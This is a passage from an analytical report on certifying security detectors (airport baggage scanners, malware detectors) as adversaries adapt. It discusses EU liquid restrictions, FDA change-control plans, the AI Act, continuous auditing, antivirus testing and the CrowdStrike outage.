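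In July 2026, the Smiths version was still the only C3 algorithm on ECAC's list without the 100 ml restriction. About 40 other C3 entries had the restriction, including a Leidos version that ECAC added in May 2026, although the list's footnote applies it to equipment first notified before August 2024. The list contains no explanation for the discrepancy.

### Compensatory measures

The volume limit was a compensatory measure, an extra security step that an authority requires while a detector's approval is limited or suspended. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) had set up the legal framework, which allows the Commission to suspend an EU Stamp without notice when it learns that equipment doesn't meet its standard. During a suspension, airports may keep using the machines they already have, with compensatory measures where appropriate. If the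 Commission withdraws the stamp instead, airports must stop using them.

Under the 2020 rules, an airport could not install any more machines of a suspended configuration. The July 2024 regulation lets the Commission allow airports to install further units under the same compensatory measures. With that permission, an airport halfway through replacing its scanners can finish and update the software later.

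The same regulation gave manufacturers another way to obtain the EU Stamp. EU countries could already approve equipment through national procedures, but that equipment was not eligible for the stamp. Since 2024 the Commission may grant the stamp if the country supplies evidence that the equipment meets the EU standard, which can spare the manufacturer a second round of tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) also requires the Commission to validate this evidence, which makes this route safer but probably slower.

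The protection a compensatory measure restores depends on how precisely the authority knows the weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty scanner flags 60% of threats, and that all the threats it misses are in one kind of item, which is found in 5% of bags. Suppose also that hand searches find 80% of the threats the scanner missed.

| Measure | Bags searched | Overall detection rate |
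|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% |
| Search bags at random | 10% | 60% + 40% × 10% × 80% ≈ 63% |
| Search every bag with the suspect item | 5% | 60% + 40% × 80% = 92% |

The targeted search takes half the work and recovers ten times as much detection. European regulators could target their response in 2024 because they knew that the problem concerned only liquids. After a successful evasion, an authority may know only that something got through. It then has to rely on random searches, and in this example staff would have to search about 94% of all bags to bring the detection rate back to 90%. Adversaries can also switch to a different item, which would undo the benefit of the targeted search. European regulators faced an easier problem because they were dealing with a technical fault, which doesn't adapt to new restrictions.

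### The airports' complaint and the regulators' caution

Airports objected to the limit from the day the Commission published it. C3 scanners cost eight times as much as the X-ray machines they replace and four times as much to maintain, according to *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024) by ACI Europe, the European branch of the airports' trade association. ACI Europe argued that airports had bought the scanners in good faith because the EU had approved them without restrictions. With a month's notice, those airports lost the main benefit for passengers and had to find extra staff, while airports that had kept their old machines lost nothing. Because the certification system rewarded waiting, operators who remember this will wait longer before buying the next new detector, which adds to certification lag.

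A year later, ACI Europe's *Europe's airports issue stark warning, calling for urgent EU leadership and action* (2025) pointed out that slow approval also delays an improvement in security, because the new scanners are better at detecting threats automatically. The EU had taken three months longer than the UK to recertify the same scanner, and airports with other manufacturers' machines did not know when theirs would be recertified. The association blamed a system that depends on voluntary cooperation between states and can't guarantee that they use the same test methods. It wants a single EU system run by the Commission.

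The regulators had evidence from several countries' laboratories that the scanners were too weak on liquids. A single missed bomb can destroy an aircraft, and the regulators could not have seen the danger beforehand in an airport's daily records. The limit meant longer queues and more staff, but they could lift it later. If they had waited for the revised software, airports would have spent most of another year accepting large containers that regulators knew the scanners could not check properly. A general limit also avoided identifying the weakest product, whereas the April decision had publicly named one model, its software version and the problem.

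The case for imposing the limit is strong, and the airports have a better complaint about how long it lasted. The regulation allowed the Commission to remove the limit for a revised configuration once ECAC's reports showed that it met the standard, so ACI Europe overstated its case in 2024 when it complained that there was no process for lifting the limit. But the regulation set no timetable, and ECAC adopted its exceptional procedure only seven months after the limit took effect. A year after the first recertification, ACI Europe's president was still asking for streamlined testing and certification, as Passenger Terminal Today's *ACI Europe president sets out five key objectives* reports.

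Temporary measures can also last far longer than intended. Governments introduced the original 100 ml limit as a temporary measure, as Calder recalls in *Airport security rules*. Twenty years later, many airports still enforce it. An authority that can always fall back on an extra restriction has less reason to hurry the technical fix, because airports and passengers bear the remaining burden.

### Planned changes to medical devices

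A pre-agreed change plan is meant to shorten the wait for a new version's approval, while a compensatory measure manages a weakness during that wait. The authority approves the plan along with the product, and the developer can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the best-developed system for this. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

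A plan under the guidance has three parts. The first describes the planned changes specifically enough for the developer to test each one. The second is a protocol that sets out, for each change, how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also specifies the performance a new version must reach. The third is an impact assessment, in which the developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

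If a new version fails its tests, the developer cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, or to the plan itself, may need a new application. All planned changes must keep the device within its intended use.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated the idea with software that monitors patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The developer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the retrained version achieves this in the agreed tests, the developer can release it without further review. If the software also turns out to predict instability 15 minutes in advance, the developer can't add that claim without further review, because the plan covered only improvements in detecting instability.

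The guidance transfers only partly to detection models. Medical devices seldom face adversaries, apart from people who attack their computer systems. Installing better software at a hospital doesn't change patients' heart rhythms, so test data from recent patients are reasonable evidence about next year's patients, provided the hospitals and their equipment stay similar. Recent threats are weaker evidence for a detector, because they show what adversaries did before they had seen the new version.

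Openness also carries a security risk. The FDA wants users to know that a device has an approved change plan and what an update has changed. A detector's operators need this information too, but adversaries could learn from a published plan when the next version is due and which weaknesses it will address. In the *FlipIt* model, an attacker can gain a lot from knowing the defender's schedule. An authority could disclose the existence and limits of a detector's plan but keep the release dates and test material confidential.

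### What a detector's plan could allow

For a malware detector, the most useful planned change would be regular retraining on newly labelled files. A hypothetical plan could let the developer retrain the same type of model every month and move the alarm threshold within a stated range. Reading a new file format, using a new kind of information about each file or switching to another type of model would still require a full application. Each retrained version would have to pass the same four tests before release.

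| Test | Files used | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats | A secret collection kept by the laboratory | Detection at most one percentage point below the originally certified version |
| Recent threats | Malware first seen after the training data end | Detection at least as high as the version in use |
| Evasive threats | Malware that antivirus products missed at first | Detection above a fixed minimum |
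| False alarms | Recent harmless files | No more than 1% flagged |

The first test checks that the detector still catches old threats after learning new ones. It compares each update with the original version because small losses can accumulate. If each monthly update could be half a percentage point worse than the last, the detector could lose six points in a year without failing a test. The third test is included because the EMBER2024 model did well on average but badly on evasive files.

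The plan also has to limit how many versions a developer can submit. If the tests wrongly pass an inadequate version 5% of the time, a developer who submits twelve inadequate versions in a year has a 46% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.95^12). The laboratory can reduce this risk by running more trials, regularly replacing part of the secret collection and telling the developer only whether a version has passed. It should also allow only one submission for each monthly release, since otherwise the developer could train twenty versions and release whichever happened to pass.

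Such a plan removes the wait for approval, but developers still have to wait for reliable labels.

A baggage detector needs a different arrangement because its developer depends on government laboratories for scans of explosives. A plan could therefore bind the authority as well as the developer. After scanning a new material, the laboratory would release some of the recordings for training and keep the rest secret for testing. The developer would retrain the algorithm, and the laboratory would replay the secret recordings through it within an agreed number of weeks. The scanner, the trays and the method of building the image would have to stay the same, or the recordings would no longer represent the scanner's output.

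The plan should set the acceptable false alarm rate in advance. TSA left updated software unused in some hold-baggage scanners for years. If a false alarm limit and a trial at a few airports had been agreed, TSA would have had to decide by a certain date whether to switch the software on.

ECAC has a lighter procedure for changes that don't affect detection, and used it for many entries in its July 2026 list. That procedure would not cover retraining, which is meant to change what the scanner detects, so the laboratory would still have to test every version.

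### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan can cover a threat that nobody has imagined if somebody foresaw the kind of change needed to detect it. If a new explosive looks different in a scan, retraining may be enough, as long as the scanner can measure the difference. Otherwise, the airport needs new hardware, and no retraining plan will help. Similarly, a plan to retrain liveness checks on new masks and photographs would not have prepared them for attacks that bypass the camera.

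The average-detection formula gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The earlier detector's detection rate falls from 95% to 60% once adversaries beat it, which takes six months on average. Without a plan, the operator gets a new version every 24 months. A plan adds a retrained version every three months, with full recertification still every 24. The estimate assumes that retraining defeats some evasion methods completely and that the others keep working until full recertification.

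| Share of evasion methods that retraining defeats | Average detection |
|---|---|
| No plan | 0.69 |
| Half | 0.74 |
| All | 0.88 |

A plan that covers half of the methods brings less than a third of the possible gain. Sooner or later adversaries find a method outside the plan, and it works until the next full recertification, however many updates the developer releases. Real adversaries might do even better, because they have a reason to look for methods that retraining can't counter. A developer therefore needs a fast route to full recertification even with a good change plan, and the authority needs a compensatory measure until recertification is complete.

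### The EU AI Act's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar principle to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, the provider does this check itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

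Most certified detectors don't learn while in use, since the developer trains a new version and then freezes it. Retraining these detectors could still fall outside the Act's definition of a substantial modification if the provider planned it in the first assessment and the intended purpose stays the same. The definition covers changes to the intended purpose, as well as changes that affect compliance and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be and, unlike the FDA's guidance, doesn't prescribe a test protocol.

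The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on the high-risk uses it lists, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The version that the European Parliament and the Council backed in 2026 moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 43(4) will not apply to airport scanners on either date. The Act places civil aviation security among the fields with their own approval systems, and only a few of its provisions apply there directly. One of them, Article 102, amends the aviation security law so that the Commission must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes detailed rules for approving security equipment that uses AI. Those requirements include accuracy and resistance to inputs designed to deceive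 a model. They do not include the rules on conformity assessment, such as Article 43, which are in another part of the Act.

A scanner manufacturer therefore can't use Article 43(4) to release a retrained algorithm. Under the 2020 aviation rules, airports must install equipment with the hardware and software versions recorded in the EU's database, so each new detection algorithm needs its own entry. The Commission could add to those regulations a rule on planned changes, and it can amend them quickly when it considers a matter urgent, as it did with the 2024 measures.

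The exception also has limited reach among other detection models. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components, so a typical malware detector is unlikely to be high-risk. They also exclude AI provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services. A face-recognition system that searches a crowd for people on a watch list is a clearer candidate for the rule, and those people may well try to avoid recognition.

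### Expiry dates

Suspensions and change plans require someone to act, but an expiry date takes effect even if nobody has noticed a problem. The date can apply to a certificate, as with the five-year limits for encryption products, or to the standard it is based on, as with European baggage scanners.

The 2026 aviation regulation sets different minimum standards for explosives-detection systems according to when an airport installed them.

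| Installation date | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| Before 1 September 2022 | 3 |
| 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2027 | 3.1 |
| From 1 September 2027 | 3.2 |

This means airports don't have to replace working machines whenever the standard changes. But the rule sets no date by which the oldest group must reach standard 3.1, so two machines installed a month apart in 2022 can operate to different standards for years. A date that applies only to new installations controls how quickly better detectors enter the fleet, but limiting how long the weakest remain requires a date for ending the use of old ones.

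An expiry date can also pass before the replacement is ready. EU rules required explosives trace detectors to use new chemical-detection algorithms by 1 October 2025, but the laboratories had not finished testing them. On 27 February 2026, almost five months after that deadline, the Commission adopted a regulation that moved it to 31 December 2026. Keeping the old deadline could have left airports without compliant equipment, so the extension was reasonable. But manufacturers and airports that expect extensions have less reason to prepare on time.

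The average-detection model can help in setting the length of a certificate. Under this model, a detector has an even chance of remaining unbeaten for about 0.69 × A months, where A is the mean adaptation time in months. This period is about four months if adaptation takes six months on average, and about 17 months if it takes two years. A detector would have an even chance of remaining unbeaten throughout a five-year certificate only if adaptation took more than seven years on average. A five-year certificate might suit detectors for some aviation threats, but it would be far too long for a product that people can test repeatedly at home.

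These calculations need an estimate of A, which field records rarely provide. An authority could start with a short validity period and extend it when adaptive tests and field checks find no serious loss of detection. It should decide beforehand what happens when the certificate expires. Officials will be under pressure to grant an extension if their only other option is to switch the detector off. They can let the certificate expire without closing the checkpoint if the detector can stay in use with a specified compensatory measure.

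### Conditions checked at run time

Some conditions can change within minutes, too fast for a committee to review. *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) develops certificates for such cases. It covers machines that connect to one another in use, such as a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers. Nobody can certify every possible combination beforehand, but each manufacturer can state what its machine guarantees and under what conditions.

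A conditional safety certificate contains several guarantees, ranked from strong to weak. Each guarantee depends on a logical combination of conditions, some concerning guarantees from the connected machine and others concerning facts the system can check while running, such as whether a sensor is working. Engineers write the certificate, and assessors approve all of it before use. At run time, software evaluates the conditions and selects the strongest guarantee they support. If none applies, the system must switch to a safe state, for example by returning control to the driver.

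An authority could write a similar certificate for a baggage scanner. In this hypothetical example, the scanner would check its software and latest image-quality result, and the authority would send it a signed notice about known weaknesses.

| Conditions | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| Certified software, good image quality, no notice in force | Liquids up to 2 litres may stay in the bag |
| Certified software, good image quality, notice about liquids | Liquids up to 100 ml only |
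| Any other software version or poor image quality | Staff send bags to another scanner |

With this certificate, the authority could have imposed the European liquid limit on every scanner within hours by issuing one notice. Airports would still have needed time to inform passengers and reorganise their checkpoints, but the assessors would already have examined the restricted mode. Lifting the limit after a software fix would still have required laboratory tests.

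EU rules already attach comparable conditions to dogs that search for explosives. A dog and its handler may work only with the method and in the areas the authority has approved them for. They must train at random times in each of those areas, and the training must measure how well the dog detects explosives there.

Schneider and Trapp designed their certificates for safety, where the main dangers are faults and unsuitable combinations of machines. Software can check a version number or a sensor in a fraction of a second, but no sensor can detect that adversaries have found a way around the detector. The certificate would therefore continue to permit normal use until somebody discovered the evasion and issued a notice. Anyone who could forge or block these notices could leave thousands of scanners in the wrong mode, so an authority would have to protect the notice channel as carefully as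 the detection software.

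## Continuous certification and the risks of fast updates

A conditional certificate restricts a detector only after someone reports a weakness. Under continuous certification, the certificate's validity depends on evidence collected repeatedly while the detector is in use. The authority limits or revokes the certificate if the evidence falls below an agreed level or stops arriving.

### The assessment loop

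A European standards body published a detailed procedure for this in January 2026, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). The method, known as CABCA, comes largely from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. The institute played a key role in the consortium behind the specification, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. For an invented malware detector, the loop would work like this:

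1. The maker lists the requirements that apply to the product. One of them is that the detector must keep finding new malware.
2. The maker turns each requirement into a measure with a threshold and a schedule. Here, the detector must flag at least 90% of malware first seen in the past week, and the maker measures this weekly and after every new version.
3. Software collects evidence from the running system, such as logs, model files and test results.
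4. Software compares the results with the thresholds and reports any failures.
5. The certifying body reviews the report and renews, limits or revokes the certificate. If the maker has to fix something, the next cycle checks the fix.

A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event, such as a security anomaly or a sudden change in the data. ETSI lets makers assess themselves, use an outside auditor or apply to a certification body. In the most automated version, the certification body's software reads the evidence as it arrives and can renew or revoke a "living certificate" without waiting for a meeting.

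The choice of measure decides what the loop can notice. One of the specification's two invented examples is a model that forecasts sales, and it uses the population stability index to detect changes in the data. The index divides the data into bands and compares the share in each band during training (q) with the share now (p):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

In the example, the index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, so the system temporarily loses its conforming status and the maker gets eight days to retrain it. This check is reasonable for sales forecasts, but like the drift alarms at the hypothetical checkpoint, it would miss a few smugglers. If ten of 70,000 bags moved from a high-score band holding 2% of all bags to a low-score band holding 90%, the index would rise by about one millionth.

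ETSI's other example is an assistant that must not leak personal data. A scanner finds leaks in 0.3% of the assistant's outputs, below the limit of 0.5%, so the assistant passes. But if the scanner finds only half of all leaks, the true rate is 0.6% and the assistant should fail. The measured rate falls as the scanner misses more leaks. A detector's maker would face the same problem when counting missed threats.

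A maker may also accept a risk instead of reducing it, and the assessment then leaves that risk out. If nobody challenged this choice, a detector could keep its certificate indefinitely without anyone testing it against an adaptive attacker. An outside auditor can object, but a maker that assesses itself has no such check. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the method, although ETSI expects future European standards to call for continuous assessment.

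### Three certificates for a malware detector

Auditors also have to decide what to examine. In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) describe a certification model as a triple ⟨p, ToC, E⟩, where p is the property to certify, ToC is the target of certification and E is the procedure for collecting evidence. They argue that a machine-learning product needs three certification models, one each for its training data, its training process and the finished model.

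They tried the scheme on a deep-learning malware detector that monitors a computer's performance data. The property was robustness against attackers who alter that data to hide malware.

| Target | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No deliberately corrupted samples | Passed |
| Training process | Uses two named techniques for hardening models | Failed, because it used neither |
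| Finished model | Flags more than 95% of malware disguised by the testers | Failed, because it flagged none |

The failed process check helps explain why the model did so badly, which testing the model alone would not have done. But a list of approved techniques can go out of date, just as a list of threats can. A detector hardened by a newer method would fail the process check, and one that used both techniques might still miss disguised malware.

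Anisetti and colleagues would let an authority issue a separate certificate for each target or merge the results. Separate certificates seem unwise for a detection model, because this detector could have been certified for its data and advertised as certified while missing every disguised sample.

They largely left the question of what happens to a certificate after the first assessment to future work. *EMERALD*, a research project on cloud certification, reports that some of the same researchers later added continuous assessment to their framework for cloud services. *EMERALD* (2025) also points out that such schemes often need a new test for each new type of evidence. For a detector, the slow step would then be writing the test for a new threat, however often the assessment runs.

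### What has been tried

The best practical trial of the Fraunhofer method involved cloud security. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes a pilot with two services that banks use to exchange sensitive data with regulators. Software collected evidence from both services, checked it against some of the relevant requirements and sent the results to a certifying body, which issued a certificate. The pilot showed that the technology worked, but it didn't measure whether continuous auditing found problems sooner than an ordinary audit or made the banks harder to attack.

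Knoblauch and Großmann had only a first technical demonstration for machine learning. A later trial, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025), applied part of a medical-device questionnaire to a system that answers questions about medical images. Neither involved adversaries. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* claims that the method eliminates the gaps between traditional audits, which typically happen every six to twelve months. The method can eliminate gaps in measurement, but a daily assessment will miss a threat that no measure covers, just as an annual one will.

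A proposal for military aircraft has the same weakness. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested their scheme on a model that recognises vehicles from the air. Monitoring revealed vehicles and conditions missing from the training data, which is useful evidence of drift. The robustness tests covered blur, noise and partly hidden vehicles but not deliberate deception, although an enemy has good reason to disguise a vehicle. The scheme also adds weighted scores into a single total out of 100, so good documentation can partly make up for a model that performs badly.

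### Recurring antivirus tests

Antivirus products have had something close to continuous certification for years. *Certified Security* sets out the rules of AV-TEST, a German laboratory that tests Windows products every month and publishes results every two months. A product can earn up to six points each for protection, effect on the computer's speed, and usability, which includes false alarms. It needs 10 of the 18 points for a seal, so strong scores elsewhere can compensate for mediocre protection. A maker can keep using the seal for up to a year after its testing contract ends.

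AV-TEST lets antivirus products update themselves and stay online throughout testing. Its real-world test uses only malware the lab discovered within the previous 24 hours, and another test uses widespread malware from the previous four weeks, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*. Unlike an airport scanner's approval, the antivirus seal in effect covers the maker's ability to keep the product current, so the maker can release several updates a day without applying for approval.

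The British company Virus Bulletin runs a narrower test about once a quarter. Its *VB100 procedures* set grades from A+, for detecting at least 99.5% of common malicious files, down to D, for at least 75%. Products that detect fewer, or raise too many false alarms, fail. The maker has at least a week to dispute the results. It cannot withdraw once data collection has started, and Virus Bulletin publishes the report even if the product fails. If the maker sends all its users a faulty update during the test, Virus Bulletin may publish that result too.

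AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, runs its main protection test over two four-month periods a year and grades products from Standard to Advanced+. It gives lower awards to products that raise too many false alarms.

AMTSO, an industry body for anti-malware testing, reviews whether laboratories follow its testing standard. Its *Compliance Confirmation AV Test Windows Consumer June 2025* (2025) confirmed that AV-TEST's test of 14 products in March and April followed the standard. Only one company commented, on behalf of three products, and it raised no concerns. The review covers the fairness of the procedure, so it provides little evidence of how well the test predicts protection against malware that the laboratory never found.

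It is hard to show that recurring tests made antivirus products better. Most major products take part, so there is no good comparison group, and a rising score could reflect either better protection or closer attention to what laboratories measure. Every antivirus product on VirusTotal at first missed the evasive files in EMBER2024, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the scores.

### Continuous authorisation in the US government

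Two large US government schemes rely on continuous monitoring. They judge how well an organisation protects a computer system but don't measure how many threats a detection model finds.

A military system traditionally receives an authority to operate for up to three years. In February 2022 the Defense Department's chief information security officer described a continuous version, which has no fixed end date as long as the system stays within the accepted level of risk. To qualify, a programme must continuously monitor its security controls, actively defend against attacks, and build software through an approved process that tests each change. A senior official can withdraw the authority if the programme stops meeting these conditions. The main attraction is that the programme can release updates faster, because it doesn't need a new authorisation for each one.

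The FedRAMP programme authorises cloud services for federal agencies. Under its established rules, providers scan their systems for vulnerabilities every month and report the results, and an independent assessor tests a selection of controls every year. Providers have 30 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. If a provider falls behind, officials can demand a corrective plan, then suspend or revoke the authorisation. In 2025 the programme began testing FedRAMP 20x, a new approach that replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks.

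| Scheme | Cycle | Who tests | What the maker or operator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST, Windows | Monthly tests, results every two months | Independent laboratory | Seal |
| Virus Bulletin, VB100 | About quarterly | Independent laboratory | Certified status |
| AV-Comparatives, main protection test | Two four-month periods a year | Independent laboratory | Award level |
| Continuous authority to operate | Ongoing | The programme's own team and government assessors | Permission to run the system |
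| FedRAMP, established rules | Monthly scans, annual assessment | Provider each month, independent assessor each year | Authorisation for federal use |

Published figures on the two government schemes mostly cover compliance, cost and approval time. They don't show whether monitored systems suffer fewer successful attacks than similar systems under periodic review. This comparison would be difficult because important systems attract more attackers and probably receive closer monitoring.

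### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its detection product, Falcon, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that were already crashing could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff often had to repair them one at a time. Bringing about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations back online took ten days.

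CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the software fairly slowly, and sent out small content files much more often that specified which behaviour the software should look for. The July update was a content file meant to detect a technique that attackers use to pass messages between programs.

According to the company's root-cause analysis, published that August, the file contained a rule with 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier files of this type had accepted any value in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm. The July file required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine.

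| Safeguard | New version of the software | Content file of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Yes | Yes, but the checking program wrongly assumed there would be 21 values |
| Trial on a small group first | Yes | No |
| Customer can delay the update | Yes | No |
| Microsoft's driver certification | Yes | No, because it covered the driver and not later content |

CrowdStrike had tested the general type of rule in March and used it in several earlier files without trouble. It relied on that record and the automated check, and did not test the new file on real machines before sending it everywhere.

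The failure is strong evidence against releasing updates without adequate tests, but it doesn't show that detectors should wait months for approval. An hour-long trial would probably have exposed this fault. The failure also shows why a certificate must cover data files that change a detector's behaviour, since Microsoft had certified the driver but a file outside the certificate made it crash.

Continuous assessment would not have prevented the failure if it had begun only after the release. ETSI's specification calls for an assessment whenever a maker deploys a new model, but millions of machines could already be down by the time the first reports arrived. An authority would need to require testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

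CrowdStrike has corrected the mismatch, made the software check that a value exists before reading it, and improved the automated checks. It now sends content files to a small group first and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also hired two outside companies to review its code and quality control. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. In 2025 it began giving some of them early access to tools for running their products outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to stop the whole machine.

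### What staged release can catch

Staged release works well for faults that are quickly visible. If an update crashes one machine in a thousand, a first group of 5,000 machines has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one crash. Software can then halt the release. *AssuranceOps*, an article by DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses industrial safety, reports that developers of safety-critical AI often already have trial releases and the ability to return to an earlier version. Knoblauch and Großmann would also measure how long it takes to restore a model's previous version and how much each new version changes performance. If a product can crash a computer, the computer must be able to restore the old version without the maker's servers.

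The delay does little harm if adversaries take months to adapt. In the average-detection example, with an adaptation time of six months and a new version every month, giving adversaries a one-day head start lowers average detection by only about 0.2 percentage points. If adversaries need only a day on average, a version with the same head start has a 37% chance of still being unbeaten when it enters general use. Makers can therefore stage almost every change to a model, but a list of phishing addresses may have to go out within minutes, so its format must be restricted enough that a bad entry cannot crash anything.

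A staged release is much less useful for detecting a loss of protection. If an update lowers the detection rate from 95% to 80%, the first 5,000 machines to receive it will keep running, and their owners will probably notice nothing. Only a test against known threats is likely to expose such a fault before the update reaches everyone.

### Tuning to the test

Makers have a commercial reason to focus on whatever the laboratory measures. In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted products with Bitdefender's detection engine switched on, although it was switched off in the versions most users received. The laboratories concluded that those users had much weaker protection than the tested versions provided, and revoked the company's awards for that year.

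Laboratories can prevent this kind of substitution by getting the product the way a customer would. Virus Bulletin tries to test versions available to the general public and reports any important difference from normal use. It also builds new test sets frequently. If it has to show a maker some of the samples while solving a technical problem, it can postpone the test until it has a set with samples the maker has not seen.

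Secret, changing test sets stop a maker from memorising the answers, but it can still specialise in the sort of threat that the laboratory can easily collect. VB100 covers common malicious files, so a maker could earn an A+ and still neglect rare attacks on important targets. A laboratory could counter this by adding unannounced adaptive tests in which testers choose their own methods. These tests cost more and give less repeatable results, so they would suit a yearly or quarterly cycle better than a daily one.

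### Evidence from the company being judged

Under ETSI's specification, the maker defines the scope, chooses the measures and runs the equipment that collects the evidence. A certification body that only reads this stream of evidence would depend heavily on the company it is judging.

Knoblauch and Großmann acknowledge that a maker could alter the evidence. They propose that an auditor inspect the collection software, record its digital fingerprint and have it run in a sealed environment. Each batch of evidence would carry the auditor's signature, and any change to the software would require a new inspection. The certification body would keep a public record of the schedule so it could see when a report was missing.

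These measures make it harder to falsify results, but they can't show that the inputs were representative. A maker could send easy files to the sealed detector and hard ones elsewhere, and every signature would still be valid. An independent laboratory avoids this problem by sending its own threats through the ordinary product. The maker's records are better for questions a laboratory can't answer from outside, such as which version each customer runs and how often the threshold changes.

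The research also needs more independent testing. Fraunhofer researchers devised the method and ran the early trials, and one of them, Jürgen Großmann, chairs the ETSI working group on testing AI (ETSI, 2026). This is normal for a new method, but nobody without a stake in it has yet shown that it improves a detector's protection.

### What frequent results tell adversaries

Adversaries could use a public certificate that is updated daily to learn when a detector becomes weak, and a detailed report to learn what kind of threat it misses. A published monthly grade adds little for malware writers, who can already test their files privately, but a notice that an airport scanner has just failed a test on a certain material would be valuable to smugglers and terrorists.

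The authority can publish less detail, or delay publication until the maker has fixed the problem. It can also send operators a restriction without giving the reason. But customers then know less about what they are buying, and the secrecy that hides a detector's weakness can also hide the authority's inaction. A reasonable compromise for scanners would be to give an independent inspector the full results at once and publish them after a fixed period, unless the inspector agrees that the weakness is still dangerous.

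### Revoking a widely used product

An authority may hesitate to revoke a certificate if thousands of organisations depend on the product. After intruders read US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud in 2023, the government's Cyber Safety Review Board sharply criticised the company's security, but agencies kept using the service. The board recommended that FedRAMP be able to conduct special reviews after serious incidents, which is more realistic than making the whole government change email providers immediately.

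The Qihoo case shows that testers can act against a company with very many users, but doing so was relatively easy for the laboratories because losing an award didn't switch off anyone's antivirus software. Revocation is much harder for an authority whose decision would close checkpoints. That authority needs smaller steps it can take quickly, such as the limit on liquids that the European Commission imposed on cabin-bag scanners in 2024.

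Frequent tests also produce more failures by chance. If a good detector has a 1% chance of failing each daily test through bad luck, and the results are independent, it has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year. Revoking its certificate automatically after any failure would make the certificate almost useless. If the authority acts only after two failures in a row, the chance of a mistaken revocation falls to about 4% a year. Waiting the extra day does little harm unless the failure is very large, in which case the authority could restrict the product at once and investigate afterwards.

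### The cost for small makers

Continuous certification requires monitoring software, staff who understand both the product and the rules, and fees for auditors. Much of this cost is the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten thousand. GAO reported in 2024 that estimates of the cost of a FedRAMP authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. If small makers leave the market, more operators will depend on the same few detectors, and a method that defeats one of them will be worth more to adversaries.

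*Continuous auditing certification*, Knoblauch's white paper from the project that ran the banking pilot, describes three levels of continuous certification. At the cheapest level, the company continuously assesses itself. At the middle level, the company also holds an ordinary certificate from an outside auditor. At the most demanding level, the auditor controls both the original certification and the continuous assessment. The cheaper levels would help small companies, but self-assessment is least convincing for a detector, because its maker rarely learns of a miss and has little reason to look for one.

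Sharing the expensive parts would be better. An opinion article in Biometric Update calls for governments, companies and laboratories to pool newly discovered attacks and keep common test sets up to date, with laboratories as long-term evaluation partners. A small maker could then pay for access to a laboratory's tests instead of building its own collection. To save more, DNV suggests working out which parts of the evidence a change affects and repeating only those tests. This is safest for changes to separate parts of a product. Retraining can alter how a model responds to every kind of threat, so the laboratory should then repeat all its detection tests.

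### Threats without samples

No assessment loop can directly measure how well a detector catches a threat that nobody has a sample of. The malware AV-TEST uses in its tests may be less than 24 hours old, but the laboratory has to find it first. If an attacker uses a new program against a single company and nobody notices, the program never enters a test set, and the detector's score stays the same.

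More frequent assessment helps only a little against such threats. Suppose a new method stays undiscovered for 90 days, and laboratories then add it to their tests. The detector will fail an assessment after another 15 days on average if assessments are monthly, or after half a day if they are daily. Daily assessment therefore cuts the total from 105 days to 90.5, or by about 14%, but requires 30 times as many assessments. Discovering the method in half the time would save 45 days.

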